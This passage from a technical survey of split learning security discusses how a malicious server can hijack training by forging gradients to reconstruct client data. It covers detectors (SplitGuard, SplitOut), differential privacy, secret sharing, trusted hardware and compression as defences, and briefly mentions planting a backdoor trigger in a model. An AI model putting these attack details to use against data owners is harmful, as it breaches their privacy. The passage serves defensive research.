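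Fu and colleagues then tried four ways for a server to make its gradients depend on the labels. The server could mix in 80% honest gradients, give the discriminator a separate output for each class, alternate ten honest steps with ten forged ones, or feed the labels into its encoder. The detector caught all four. The mixed gradients looked honest at first on MNIST and CelebA, but the classifier learned faster than the discriminator, so the classifier's gradients shrank and the forged ones came to dominate the mix.

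Fu and colleagues give no false-alarm rate over many runs, and detection became less reliable with batches of 16 and with unevenly distributed MNIST classes. Their proof that forged gradients show no class difference relies on the label being absent from the discriminator's loss. But forged gradients also depend on the activations, which are often similar for records of the same class, so the gradients may still differ by class. They also did not test a server that trains honestly for several passes before it starts hijacking, so a client has to keep checking throughout training. The newer attack URVFL may be harder to detect because its gradients depend on the class.

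*SplitOut* criticises both detectors for their many settings. It proposes that the client briefly train the whole network on about 1% of its data and keep the resulting gradients as examples of honest training. A standard outlier test then checks whether each new gradient is farther from its nearest examples than those examples are from their own neighbours. If most of the recent gradients are outliers, the client stops training. In tests, this caught existing attacks, including SplitSpy, with almost no false alarms. But the client must know the architecture of the server's layers and be able to run them, which would be difficult for a large language model.

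#### Detection and noise together

Detection can complement differential privacy but cannot replace it. A server that follows the protocol sends correct gradients, so no detector will catch a passive attack such as SDAR. Detection also comes after the client has sent some activations, which the server keeps.

However, a detector can protect the model as well as the data. Differential privacy limits what the server learns about a record, but the server can still ruin the model or plant a backdoor in it, such as one that makes it label any image with a small white square as a dog. *SplitOut* tested its method against both backdoor and reconstruction attacks.

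*SplitGuard* suggests pairing detection with DP-SGD, because noise on the weight updates slows the attack and gives the client more time to notice it. Noise on the activations may make detection harder, because strong noise lowers the model's accuracy, and the false alarms in the table became more common as accuracy fell. Neither *SplitGuard* nor Fu and colleagues tested this combination. The alarm can also leak information, like any stopping rule that depends on private labels, so a strict count of the client's privacy loss would have to include it.

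### Hiding the activations with cryptography

Cryptography can let a server compute on activations it cannot read. *Make Split, not Hijack* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2024) uses function secret sharing, which divides a function f between two servers so that f = f₀ + f₁ and neither share reveals f. The client adds a random mask to its activations and sends the masked version to both servers. Each server evaluates its share, and the two results add up to the true output. Unlike the noise in differential privacy, the mask cancels out of the result, so it can be as large as the client likes.

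They trained a small network on MNIST for ten passes. The table shows one run of each version and excludes the traffic needed to set up the shared functions.

| Version | Training time | Data exchanged in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split learning | 1.4 minutes | 667 MB | 99.29% |
| Secret sharing for the whole network | 1,272 minutes | 3,864 MB | 97.29% |
| Secret sharing for the server's layers only | 192 minutes | 1,336 MB | 97.26% |

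Splitting the network makes secret sharing more than six times faster, because the client runs its own layers on unencrypted data. The combination is still about 135 times slower than ordinary split learning.

The protection depends on the two servers not combining their information. In this version, the servers also see the labels and the model's output. *Split Happens* (Khan, Budzys and Michalas, 2025) moves the last layer to the client and shares the labels between the servers in masked form, so neither server can read them alone.

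Both papers assume a server that follows the protocol. The 2024 paper's proposition that the server cannot hijack the client rests on this assumption, although hijacking by definition means departing from the protocol. Some protection may still hold against a malicious server. If the client adds up the two servers' shares of the gradient, one dishonest server could alter its share to push f in a direction of its choice, which could damage the model. Reading the data would be harder because the server would not see the client's activations, which the hijacking attack needs both to train its discriminator and to reconstruct the images.

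Homomorphic encryption achieves something similar with a single server but has even higher overhead. Liu and colleagues judge that it currently requires too much computation and communication for split fine-tuning of language models. As in the encrypted heartbeat systems, the returned gradients can still reveal the labels.

If the cryptography keeps the activations secret, the client doesn't need to add noise to them. It may still need DP-SGD to protect the records from whoever receives the trained model.

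### Checking the server's code

Gawron and Stubbings propose requiring every part of the split network to run a certified version of the training code. A trusted execution environment could enforce this. The processor signs a fingerprint of the code loaded in its protected area, and the client checks the fingerprint before sending anything. This would stop the server from swapping in a discriminator.

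They did not build or test such a system. The signature confirms which code is running, but someone still has to read that code to check that it trains the agreed task. The signature also doesn't stop the operator from restarting the program from a saved state, a weakness that Takagi and Hasegawa exploited in federated learning. The protected program would also have to run on the server's fast hardware, or the client would lose the benefit of outsourcing the work.

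If the client trusts the protected program, it can send activations without noise and let the program add noise to the batch's gradients. This is central differential privacy, which loses less accuracy, but the guarantee depends on the hardware and the program. A client that still adds its own noise keeps its privacy bound if the hardware fails.

### Sending less information

The client can also remove detail from its records before f processes them. Gawron and Stubbings tried this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data vary most and describes each item by its position along a few of them. They compressed CelebA photographs to four or two components and ran the hijacking attack for up to 100,000 iterations. The task was to predict whether the person was male or female. The people in the reconstructions were no longer identifiable, although some distinctive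 features could remain visible.

PCA has an advantage over a penalty in the training loss because forged gradients cannot restore what the client removed before f. But it does not limit what the server learns from the remaining components. In this experiment, those components were supposed to be enough to predict a person's gender, so the server could presumably learn that too. Gawron and Stubbings warn that an attacker might still infer sensitive properties and that the model might become less useful, but they do not report its accuracy.

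PCA could reduce the noise needed for differential privacy. If the digit client sent four components clipped to length 1 instead of its 864 activations, the length of the noise would fall from about 285 to 19, with the same guarantee. The client should compute the components from public data, because components computed from its own records would reveal something about those records.

*LightSplit*, from 2026, compresses the activations instead of the input. The client multiplies each activation vector by a fixed random matrix, reducing 4,096 numbers to as few as 128. An extra term in the training loss pulls records of the same class closer together, so less of each individual record survives. With 32-fold compression, the system kept more than 95% of the original accuracy and reduced the success of reconstruction attacks by up to a factor of seven.

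The paper gives no formal privacy guarantee and assumes an honest-but-curious server. The matrix is fixed, but gradients pass through it to f, so a malicious server can train f to put the most revealing information into the 128 numbers that remain. At 32 bits each, these numbers take up 512 bytes, a sixth of the size of an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image. The server can also outweigh the term that groups records by class, just as it can outweigh a distance-correlation penalty.

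A designer could still apply the projection before clipping and adding noise. The random matrix doesn't depend on the data, and clipping afterwards keeps the sensitivity at 2C no matter how the server changes f. With σ = 9.7 per coordinate, projecting 4,096 numbers down to 128 would cut the length of the noise vector from about 621 to 110. The noise would still be far longer than the signal, but the server's layers would have fewer noisy numbers to learn from.
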